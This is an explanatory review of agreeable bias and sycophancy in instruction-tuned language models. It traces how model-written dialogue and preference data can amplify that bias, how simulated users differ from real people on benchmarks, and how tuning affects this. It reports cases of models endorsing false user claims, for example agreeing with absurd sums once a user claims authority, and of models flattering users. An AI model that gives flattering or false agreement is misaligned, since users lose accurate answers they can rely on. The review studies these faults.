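# Agreeable bias in instruction-tuned language models and its growth when their outputs are reused as training data

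## What agreeable bias is and how generated text becomes training data

A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every word that could come next. Most familiar chatbots are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well. When these models portray people, they tend to make them more polite, positive and ready to agree than real people are. This is an example of agreeable bias, a model's tendency to produce more agreement, politeness or positive tone than people do in the same situation.

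Developers also train new models on text that these models write. They do this on purpose, because the text is cheap and available in any quantity, and unintentionally, when they collect it with other text from the web. A mild lean towards agreement might therefore grow as each model learns from the output of the one before. Lee (2023) argues in *On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning* that biases of tone and word choice could pass from one model's output into the next model's training text and become stronger each time. The essay contains no experiments, though, and a model that copied its predecessor faithfully would keep the bias at the same level, so something else would have to make it grow.

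### A refund refused, written twice

Suppose a customer tries to return an unused kettle forty days after buying it, and the receipt allows thirty. The conversation between two people might go like this. "Never opened it," the customer says. "I'd like my money back." The clerk looks at the receipt. "You're ten days over. Can't do it." "Ten days? Oh, come on." "It's printed right there." "Well, that's the last thing I buy here."

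An instruction-tuned model asked for the same scene tends to write something more like this. "Hi there! I was hoping to return this kettle, if that's possible," the customer says. "Thank you so much for coming in! I completely understand, but unfortunately our return window is thirty days." "Oh, that makes total sense. Thanks for explaining!" "Of course! Is there anything else I can help you with today?"

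The clerk refuses in both versions, but the polite one has thanks and sympathy in nearly every line, and the speakers agree more, with the customer accepting the rule and going home content. The polite version contains no sycophancy, because nobody in it endorses anything false. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even where it is false or unsound, so it can only occur when someone is using the model. If the customer pasted the receipt into a chatbot and wrongly added that the shop allows sixty days, the reply "You're right, it does" would be sycophantic.

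A text can have any one of these without the others. "Lovely kettle, and thanks for coming in, but no" is warm but concedes nothing. "Fine. I know it's late" settles the dispute without warmth, and the customer is right about the date. Suppose a chatbot reads a transcript of the quarrel and the receipt, then tells the customer "The clerk got the rule wrong". That answer is sycophantic towards the chatbot's user, although it contains no friendly words and the two people in the transcript never agree.

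*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes genuine from sycophantic agreement on questions with a known answer. Let $c$ be the user's claim, $y$ the model's answer and $y^*$ the true answer. The model agrees when $y = c$. The agreement is genuine if $c = y^*$ and sycophantic if $c \neq y^*$. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic. If the model also calls the user brilliant, that counts separately as praise, whether or not the claim is correct. The team only counted questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they would not mistake a model's inability to answer for sycophancy.

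They then looked for patterns of activity inside several models that were associated with each behaviour. Strengthening or weakening one pattern changed the matching behaviour and barely affected the others. The tests mostly used simple arithmetic and single facts, but the result suggests that reducing false agreement might not reduce flattery.

### More agreeable than whom

A model has agreeable bias if it produces agreement more often than people do in the same situation. If sixty out of a hundred real customers would argue about the kettle, but customers argue in only ten of a hundred such scenes written by a model, the model is fifty percentage points too agreeable, even if each scene is believable on its own. The bias is a property of the whole collection, so it can't be seen in any single dialogue.

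*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes ELEPHANT, a benchmark that compares how models and people reply to requests for personal advice. The same automatic judge scores both sets of replies, and the scores for people's replies set the human level. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which AI systems approved of what users had done more often than humans did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports that simulated users also tend to be more cooperative and wordier than its reference dialogues.

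Other references are possible, and they can give different results from the human one. Sycophantic agreement is measured against the truth. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures praise against what the context warrants. It defines excess praise as $\max(0, P - W)$, where $P$ is the praise in the response and $W$ is the praise justified by the quality of the contribution relative to the person's expected ability. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has done a sum but would be odd praise for an engineer who has done the same one. People also flatter each other, so a model that flattered exactly as much as they do would have no agreeable bias in the sense used here but could still fail both of these other standards.

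Agreement is often correct, as it is with the customer who has read the receipt properly and accepts the thirty-day rule. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that politeness and cooperation can look like sycophancy while being useful, so treating them all as one fault may train away good behaviour. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) says sycophancy requires three conditions together: the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the response moves towards it, and the move sacrifices the model's independent judgement. Warmth or agreement alone does not qualify. These conditions do not require a factual error, which is why "unsound" belongs beside "false" in the definition of sycophancy.

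Giving way under pressure needs the same care, because a model may drop either a right answer or a wrong one when the user objects. A model that never changed its answers would keep the right ones, but it would also keep all its mistakes.

### From base model to assistant

Most developers now follow roughly the training pipeline that Yang and colleagues describe. It begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the text in a very large and mixed collection. If a base model is given the opening of an angry complaint, it will continue with whatever tends to follow such openings in its training text, which may well be more anger.

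Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good answers so that those answers become more probable. This is imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT. It makes the model's answers more like the examples, including in manner, but doesn't indicate which answers would have been worse.

Preference training supplies that information. People or other models compare responses to the same prompt and mark one as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. An instruction-tuned model is one that has gone through imitation training, usually followed by preference training.

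One method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well, so any bias in the scores carries over to its answers.

The reward gap measures one such slant. It is the average reward for responses that agree with the user minus the average reward for responses that correct the user, on the same prompt. If answers that confirm the imaginary sixty days average 1.4 and answers that point to the receipt average 1.1, the gap is 0.3, and training on those scores favours the wrong answer.

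Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, give the reward implicit in the method as

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the update. If training doubles the probability of a response, its implicit reward is $\beta \ln 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. DPO pushes this quantity up for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The model thus learns from the difference within each pair. Courtesy that both responses share gives it little to learn from, while a small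 surplus of courtesy on the chosen side, repeated over many thousands of pairs, can add up.

### Four routes from output to training data

In one round, a model generates text and the next model trains on it. Amplification means that a tendency rises over rounds above its level in the first model, so a strong bias that later models inherit but do not strengthen does not count. Selection is any filter, ranking or rating that keeps some generated texts for training and drops others, and it can favour agreeable text even when nobody intends it to.

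In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) sorted generated data into labels, preferences, instructions, simulated conversations and free text, and noted that each kind can be used to make the others. Four routes into training data matter most for agreeable bias.

In a simulated dialogue, a language model writes one or all of the speakers. In *DiaSynth*, Suresh, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a model split 16 broad topics into subtopics, invent six personas for each subtopic, and write conversations between pairs of personas. The prompt included the conversation's emotional state and formality. They used the results to fine-tune models that summarise dialogue. Before generating any conversations, they selected for variety by dropping subtopics and personas that were too similar to others.

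The method has since been used on a much larger scale. NVIDIA generated about 700,000 conversations for its 30-billion-parameter model *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) by having one copy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B play the user and another play the assistant. The copy playing the user could end the conversation at any point, to prevent repetition. The description of this step mentions no quality filter.

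A user simulator is a model that plays the human user to test or train an assistant. *WRIT* (2026) pairs one with an assistant that can operate software tools and trains only on dialogues in which the assistant completed the task correctly. This filter checks only the outcome, so a dialogue with an implausibly patient simulated customer passes as easily as one with a realistic customer, and perhaps more easily if patient customers make tasks simpler to finish.

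**A stronger model's answers.** A stronger model writes replies to prompts, which may come from real people, and a weaker model learns to imitate those replies. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used this method on a much larger scale than simulated dialogue. One part of its chat data has 4.6 million examples, with prompts from existing collections and answers by GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen3 models.

For programming problems that came with tests, the developers kept only the answers that produced correct code. Where no tests existed, they generally preferred longer reasoning. Chat has no similar test for too much sympathy, so the student model can learn the teacher's manner unfiltered.

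**Ranked responses.** Preference training always includes selection, because every pair of responses has a winner and a loser. A person, a model or a rule that ignores the text can pick the winner. Blank and colleagues describe how the Allen Institute for AI built the preference data for its open model, Olmo 3. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The label depended only on which model wrote the response, so anything the larger model did more often than the smaller one counted as better. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winners and losers from responses written by a pool of 23 open models.

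The remaining 10,000 pairs were conversations of several turns. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists half of them as "self-talk" and half as "synthetic context", so simulated conversation is also used in preference training. Selection can have side effects. According to the same paper, preference data often promotes overly long answers, and the developers had to take separate steps to counter this.

Training data collected from the web can include generated text without anyone deciding to use it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the web pages open to automated collection in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, and that the share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found clear signs of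 AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, but on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT appeared.

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Bestvater and colleagues report what one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues combine detectors and correct for missed AI text and false alarms. Language does not explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues find AI text more common on English pages than on others.

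Neither number is the share of generated text in any model's training data. Developers filter what they collect, and the share also depends on which sites they use. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected.

Many people select the text on this route, from those who decide what to publish to the developers who clean the collected pages, and their selection is loose. Lee expected it to miss a slightly too cheerful tone. Users throw a text away when they notice an invented fact or an open prejudice, but the tone gives them no reason to. Some evidence suggests that it does get through. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, a team from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University tested six common beliefs about the effect of AI text on the web, using English-language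 sites sampled monthly from August 2022 to May 2025. Only two held up statistically, and one of them was a shift towards positivity.

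## How simulated speakers differ from real people

The most direct test for agreeable bias is to give models and people the same role. Two teams have done this with τ-bench, a test for customer-service assistants. In each task, the customer has an errand, such as returning an air purifier or changing a flight, and the assistant has a policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing orders. Normally a language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the order database with the expected result and marks the task as passed or failed.

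### The same errands with people and models

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 models playing the same customers. Together, the people covered all 165 airline and retail tasks three times. The assistant was always GPT-5.2, so a consistent difference in outcome had to come from the customers.

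The people were much curter than GPT-4o. They used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and a polite word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" in 15.3%, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. When the assistant asked one customer for a name and ZIP code, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273" and added, before the assistant asked anything else, that it didn't remember the order number. The simulated customer finished the errand in three turns, while the person took eight.

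Simulated and human customers also reacted differently when a conversation went wrong. In an airline task, the assistant brought up a booking for the wrong route, and the human customer objected and later typed "Wrong reservation" twice. When GPT-4o played the customer, the assistant pointed out that the booking it had named was for another trip. GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right booking, but still told the assistant to add three bags to the wrong one.

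Across all tasks, GPT-4o switched to a different request in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. A program counted these switches by looking for phrases such as "instead" or "on second thought", without checking whether the assistant had just made a mistake. The count is therefore only a rough measure of how patient each customer was with errors.

Politeness varies with age and culture, so a different sample of people might have been closer to the models. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited customers in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about forty people in most groups. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks. GPT-4o served as both the assistant and the simulated customer. The researchers removed personality hints from the instructions so that neither the people nor the model would act on them.

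The simulated customers used a polite word in 39.2% of their turns, and the human participants did so in 19.9%. Rates among the human groups ranged from 15.6% for white Americans aged 18 to 34 who spoke Standard American English to 24.0% for Black Americans aged 55 and over who spoke African American Vernacular English. The participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria, all under 35, were within two percentage points of the human average. Longer messages do not explain the difference, since the model averaged 13.4 words per turn and the human groups averaged between 11.2 and 14.8.

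The assistant was also more polite to simulated customers than to real people, although it was the same model in both cases. It used polite words in 52.0% of its turns with simulated customers and 41.1% of its turns with people. A training set made from such conversations would therefore contain extra politeness from both the customer and the assistant.

### Why assistants score too well

GPT-5.2 passed 63.6% of the tasks that Zhou and colleagues set when humans played the customers. It passed more when most general-purpose models played them, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable model. A developer who tested only with that model would expect the assistant to fail about 22% of the time, rather than the 36% seen with human customers.

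Zhou and colleagues explain this by the simulators' manner. They give all the details at the start, put up with mistakes and rarely get annoyed, so the assistant never has to deal with the things that make real customers difficult. This is plausible, but the differences between simulators don't fit it neatly. The team scored how closely each one matched people on a given habit with

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

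where $M$ is how often the model shows the habit and $H$ is how often people do. A perfect match scores 100. GPT-4o's polite turns score $2 \times 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) \times 100$, or about 48.

To compare success rates, both teams sorted the tasks by difficulty and calculated an expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b w_b \left| s_b^{\mathrm{sim}} - s_b^{\mathrm{human}} \right|$$

where $s_b$ is the share of tasks passed at difficulty level $b$ and $w_b$ is the weight of that level. Suppose an assistant passes 70% of easy tasks with simulated customers and 60% with people, but 20% of hard tasks with simulated customers and 30% with people. If there are equally many of each, the averages agree perfectly, and the calibration error is still 10 percentage points.

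Excess courtesy alone can't account for the inflated scores, because simulators with a more humanlike manner weren't always closer to real customers in how hard they were to serve. GPT-5.1 had the most humanlike reactions to errors, with an average score of 88.1, yet its calibration error was 17.2 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 48.9 on reactions and 26.4 on style, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, about the same as the difference between one batch of people and another.

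Some of the differences between simulated and real speakers may arise because simulators follow instructions more closely. Seshadri and colleagues judged who was at fault in 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A simulator that follows its instructions exactly will raise the assistant's score even if it isn't especially polite or agreeable.

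The same study shows that a simulator can be a fair stand-in for one group of people and a poor one for another.

| Customers | Turns with a polite word | Tasks passed | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | 50.0% | – |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 15.6% | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 19.7% | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55+ | 22.1% | 52.1% | 14.5 |
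| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 17.4% | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | 19.9% | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55+ | 24.0% | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 20.1% | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 21.4% | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 18.7% | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated pass rate is 50.0% by design, because the researchers picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels. This is close to the 50.6% overall pass rate of Standard American English speakers, but about eleven points above the 39.4% rate of African American Vernacular English speakers. The two groups used polite words about equally often, in 19.1% and 19.7% of turns. The simulator therefore exceeded both groups' politeness about equally, so something else must explain why its pass rate was less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

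Simulated customers made the assistant look better on some tasks and worse on others. With American participants, the assistant's pass rate was 30.8% on tasks it had failed in all five attempts with the simulator. Chance explains part of this, since tasks chosen for five straight failures will include some that were unlucky and go better on later attempts. On tasks it had passed three times out of five with the simulator, its pass rate with people was only 39.0%. Chance is a poor explanation for that drop, because it would have tended to move the result up towards the assistant's 67.8% average across all retail tasks. Each group contained only three tasks, though, so one unusual task could change these figures a lot.

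Models also give more favorable reviews than people do. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant 1.11 points more human-like on a three-point scale than the participants did, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using it again. It was slightly stricter than they were about whether the assistant had finished the task, so its leniency was about how the conversation felt.

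The experiment's headline figures, 63.6% and 77.8%, are based on τ-bench's scoring, but people judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded. The gap between the two figures might therefore be larger or smaller if it were measured by customer satisfaction. The researchers also kept only the human conversations that GPT-5 judged to be well acted, and in a trial GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that one of the researchers had accepted. Careless participants are therefore probably under-represented, and they would have been harder to serve.

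### Customers spending their own money

Someone paid to play a customer may lose patience with the assistant, but can't decide that a flight isn't worth the money when the instructions say to book it. Real customers can lose interest and leave. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of these conversations.

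Chen took 193 conversations with buyers and 181 with non-buyers and stopped each one at up to three points, after 30%, 60% and 90% of the customer's messages. At each point, Claude received the real conversation so far, along with the parent's profile, and wrote the parent's next message. Under a separate prompt, Claude then labelled the real message and the simulated one on a scale of closeness to a purchase: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The bias at that point is

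$$D = \delta_{\mathrm{sim}} - \delta_{\mathrm{real}}$$

where $\delta$ is the label's number. One real parent wrote "Busy", which counts as resisting, where the simulated parent asked "How much?", which counts as considering. That gives a bias of 3.

Averaged over conversations, the bias was +0.40 for people who didn't buy and +0.09 for people who did. Among non-buyers, the simulated parents kept discussing the offer where many real ones dismissed it. Resisting messages made up 25.1% of the real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones, while considering messages made up 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. The simulated parents did not rush to buy, as the share of deciding messages was 4.3% in both groups.

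These results all depend on the labelling model, so Chen took several precautions against its errors. The model labelled the real and the simulated message after the same history, so if it rates every reply at a given point in a conversation half a step too keen, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Chen gave it nothing that came after the message, and cut off the buyers' conversations at the payment so that talk about the purchase couldn't reveal the outcome.

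Subtraction doesn't help if the labeller mistakes short messages for resistance, because real non-buyers write short messages and simulated ones don't. Chen therefore had a model from another company, DeepSeek, relabel 150 conversations. The difference between non-buyers and buyers was 0.35, compared with 0.30 in the main test. A quirk of one labeller is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but both models could make the same mistake. Chen leaves checking the labels against human judgement to future work.

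Chen concludes that the simulator's error lies almost entirely with people who don't buy, but the study's design can't establish this, however good the labels are. Two parents might have identical conversations until one writes "How much?" and later pays, while the other writes "Busy" and never does. Even a perfect simulator receives the same history for both, so it must produce the same mix of replies for both. Those replies will look too keen for the parent who leaves and too reluctant for the one who pays. Some difference in error between buyers and non-buyers would therefore appear even without any agreeable bias.

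On average, the simulated messages were about a quarter of a step too close to a purchase, and resistance was lower than in reality in both groups. This overall bias is harder to explain away. A perfect simulator's errors should cancel out across the two groups, or lean slightly toward reluctance here, because Chen oversampled buyers. When Chen told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient, the bias became +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. Chen interprets this as the same failure moved from one group to the other, but a faithful simulator would also produce roughly this pattern.

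After the agent made a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers' replies showed them considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated customers' replies. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. Regardless of who eventually bought, training a sales assistant with these simulated customers would give it too much encouragement to pitch, and testing one with them would make it seem better at pitching than it is.

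### Missing anger and cheerful personas

A simulated user has less reason to be pleasant when making a complaint. For *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, from watching and liking videos to buying things and writing to customer service. They gave eleven models each user's history and had them predict what the user did next.

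In the customer-service conversations, another model labelled each message as negative, neutral or positive. Real users often wrote strongly negative messages, while the simulated ones were mostly neutral or positive. Real users also wrote about refunds, missing items and fakes, and told people to hurry up, whereas the models relied on openings such as "Could you" and "May I ask". The team calls this a "Utopian Tendency".

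Two choices in the study affect how large the difference between simulated and real users looks. The team removed hateful and violent content from the real data, so the real users were probably angrier than the benchmark suggests, and the study may understate the difference. But the main evaluation may exaggerate it, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always writes its most likely continuation. If a third of users in some situation are furious, the most likely message may still be calm, and the model would then rarely write an angry one even if it had estimated the share of furious users correctly.

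The simulated users were also too active, which the setting can't explain. Real users took fewer than 10% of their opportunities to like, share or buy something, and Chen and colleagues report that models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash overestimated engagement by 40–60%. Doing nothing is nearly always the most likely outcome, so a model that had learned the true rates and always chose the most likely option would have underestimated engagement.

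The simulated users were also too alike. The ratio of how much a user's behaviour varied over time to how much it differed from other users' was about 0.29 for real users and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated ones. Each simulated user therefore differed from the others only slightly more than its own behaviour varied over time. Low temperature may have contributed. Still, a group of such users includes few of the unusual people who complain at length or refuse to be helped.

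Some of the positivity can enter before a simulated conversation starts. Many simulations give each speaker a persona, a short description of the person. Often a model writes this too, as in DiaSynth. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, created about a million personas with six open models and varied how much of each persona the model wrote. The simplest personas contained only age, sex, race and state, which the researchers drew from US census data. In the next versions, models added facts such as income and occupation, then opinions and tastes. In the freest version, they wrote the whole description in prose.

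An automatic sentiment tool rated the personas as more positive the more detail the models had added. Some change was inevitable, since a list of age, sex, race and state contains hardly any emotional words, but the added detail could equally have been negative. Li and colleagues had no matching self-descriptions from real people, so the result shows that models lean positive as they write more but doesn't measure how far the personas are from real people.

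Adding detail to personas affects what simulated people choose. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and voted on their behalf in the 2024 US presidential election, personas based only on census data came closest to the real result. Those with freely written descriptions gave every state to the Democrats. The study concerned political leaning rather than agreement and involved no conversations, but its results make it likely that cheerful personas would lead to more cheerful dialogue.

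### How far tuning explains it

All four comparisons with real users found the models more polite, more positive or more willing to go along than people were. The comparisons covered two languages and data from three kinds of source, but every conversation was between a customer and either a business or an assistant acting for one. The gap might be different in quarrels between friends, arguments about politics, or conversations between people who have known each other for years.

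The gap between simulated and real speakers also depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into an index of human likeness, on which different batches of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with each other. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Newer models were not reliably closer to people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, up from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the 74.7 of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The choice of simulator also changes test results. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, the same assistant, GPT-4o, went from 67.0% to 75.9% success on the full set of retail tasks.

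Chen argues that instruction tuning causes the bias, because it rewards models for being helpful and engaged, and its examples rarely include people who say they're busy and stop replying. That would explain why Claude and DeepSeek showed similar errors. But the prompt could produce some of the same behaviour. The usual τ-bench simulator receives a goal and ends the conversation once it reaches that goal, which encourages cooperation with the assistant whatever the simulator's training. Instruction tuning by itself also can't explain why models that have all gone through it differ so much.

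Models tuned differently might have helped settle this. Zhou and colleagues included four that developers had trained specifically to imitate users or sound more human, and the assistant passed fewer tasks with these models than with people. The researchers attribute this mainly to the models' difficulty following complicated role instructions, so the lower pass rate may not mean they were more realistic. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A cleaner test would give the same customer role to a base model and its instruction-tuned version, but none of the comparisons with real users did that.

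## How fine-tuning makes agreement more likely

In imitation training, a model sees many answers by one kind of speaker, an assistant who is patient, takes every request seriously and is never in a hurry. A model that has learned to write this speaker may keep some of that manner when asked to write a different one, such as a customer returning a kettle. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why simulated customers' messages contained thanks and apologies, and why simulated parents kept listening to a sales pitch.

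### The same role with and without tuning

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had base and tuned models write the human side of the same conversations. They took human messages from five collections: one from Reddit, two of people chatting with AI models, and two of people working through a task together, such as planning a trip. Seven base models and their tuned versions each received every conversation up to a certain point and generated eight versions of the human's next message. The base models continued the transcript, while the tuned models were also instructed to continue as the user.

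In one conversation, the human had a private list of ten wishes for a day out, and the assistant opened by asking how they were. The real person said they were alright and thanked the assistant. In the same role, the base model said it was doing great, while the tuned model answered the question, explained that it was in town for the day and asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, tuned models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. GPT-4o also expressed many wishes at once when it played a customer in τ-bench. These counts somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the tuned models tended to copy the wording of their list and the labelling model spotted copied wishes more easily than paraphrased ones.

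Kang and colleagues also compared whole sets of messages using MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when generated texts have a similar distribution to human ones. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and on both collections of AI chats, and the tuned models scored well below that. The results were mixed for conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel. For these, a program labelled what each message did, such as informing or requesting, and the team measured the distance between the models' three-turn sequences of labels and the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning increased the distance from 0.331 to 0.389 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.330 to 0.346 for Mistral Small, but reduced it from 0.325 to 0.321 for Qwen2.5-14B.

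None of these measures counts agreement or politeness, and a tuned model can be wordier or more repetitive than people without being more likely to agree. The study therefore supports the idea that an assistant's manner carries over into other roles, but leaves open whether its agreeableness does. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) also supports only the point about manner. It describes the messages that GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B wrote while playing users as wordy, over-hedged and more like an assistant's than a person's.

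Two tests in *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measure behavior closer to agreement. The team trained UserLM-8B, one of the purpose-built user simulators in the τ-bench comparison, on about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They then tested how it and several ordinary assistants played the user when the other side was unhelpful.

In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in about 61% of cases, and UserLM-8B in about 6%. In the other test, the user asks who sang a song, and the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests exploring unusual instruments instead. GPT-4o stuck to the original question 71.0% of the time, compared with 94.7% for UserLM-8B.

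Naous and colleagues suggest that the assistants accepted these diversions out of sycophancy, because pleasing the other speaker took priority over their instructions, but they didn't test this explanation. Their comparison also can't show that instruction tuning made GPT-4o easy to divert, because UserLM-8B's resistance to diversion may come from its own training on real users, and the researchers didn't test a base model or people. Results for the other assistants varied widely, from 55.0% for a small Llama model to 88.7% for GPT-4o mini.

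Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of instruction tuning. They trained the same kind of user simulator twice, once from a base Llama model and once from the instruction-tuned version. The simulator trained from the base model predicted real users' messages better at both model sizes they tried. Some effect of the assistant training evidently survived retraining on several hundred thousand conversations.

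Before that retraining, the tuned models instead predicted real users' messages better than their base versions did. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On messages that neither model had trained on, with a prompt describing what the user wanted, the 8-billion-parameter tuned model scored 36.3 and its base version 40.9. The 1-billion-parameter tuned model scored 20.8 and its base version 53.5. Base models are therefore not closer to people on every measure. The conflict with Kang and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, since they compared each model's perplexity on human messages with its perplexity on its own messages. A tuned model can do badly on that comparison just because its own messages are so predictable.

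### Wider evidence on base and tuned models

Evidence from tasks other than conversation also suggests that tuning makes models less like people. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychological experiments with about 208,000 participants. In one experiment, people decided whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. In almost every comparison, the base model gave the participants' actual responses a higher probability than its tuned version did.

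The average difference for instruction tuning was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation ($d = 0.11$). It grew across generations of the Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Tuned models picked the most common human response less often than base models did, which would not be expected if the difference arose simply because they commit more strongly to their favourite answer.

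Further training doesn't always have this effect. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model with extra training on people's choices in experiments, and found that it predicted people's behavior better than its starting model did on tasks outside its training data ($d = 0.28$). This fits the assistant-manner hypothesis, since it suggests that the effect of training depends on whose behavior the examples show.

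Games in which people accept or refuse offers bear more directly on agreement. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their tuned versions at predicting 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games that people played only once, tuned models predicted better in about four times as many comparisons as base models did.

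The team's explanation is that tuned models predict the behaviour people approve of. Predicting approved behaviour works for a simple, isolated choice, but people who have dealt with each other for several rounds also bluff and retaliate. Such a model could plausibly also overestimate how often people accept, but the study can't detect this because it scored each model by the correlation between its predictions and people's decisions. A model that put every chance of acceptance twenty percentage points too high would get the same score as one that got them all right.

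### Sycophancy in early tuned models

Several years earlier, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared base and tuned models for agreement with users rather than agreement between characters. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, they tested Google's PaLM models, which had 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. In each prompt, a user introduced themselves, stated a view and asked for the model's opinion on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. None of the questions had a correct answer. When the researchers removed the user's view, the models showed no preference for the answers that would have matched it, so the models had been responding to the user when they agreed.

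Flan-PaLM-8B repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than PaLM-8B. Sycophancy also increased with model size, rising by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter model and by another 10.0% from there to the largest. The team found no clear reason for this, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the user's view.

These results matter for the assistant-manner hypothesis because Google made Flan-PaLM by imitation training on a large collection of language tasks, without preference training. Imitation alone therefore increased sycophancy in these models. But most of the tasks had short, set answers, which could hardly have taught a model warmth. Wei and colleagues propose instead that the training data never distinguished between a user's opinions and instructions, so the models learned to follow both. If they are right,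 a model can become sycophantic without acquiring a friendly manner.

The team then wrote 2,500 obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked the Flan-PaLM models whether they agreed with them. All but the smallest model rejected the sums almost every time. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed the sum, the models tended to switch and agree. The team tested only tuned models on the sums, so the experiment does not show whether tuning causes this switch.

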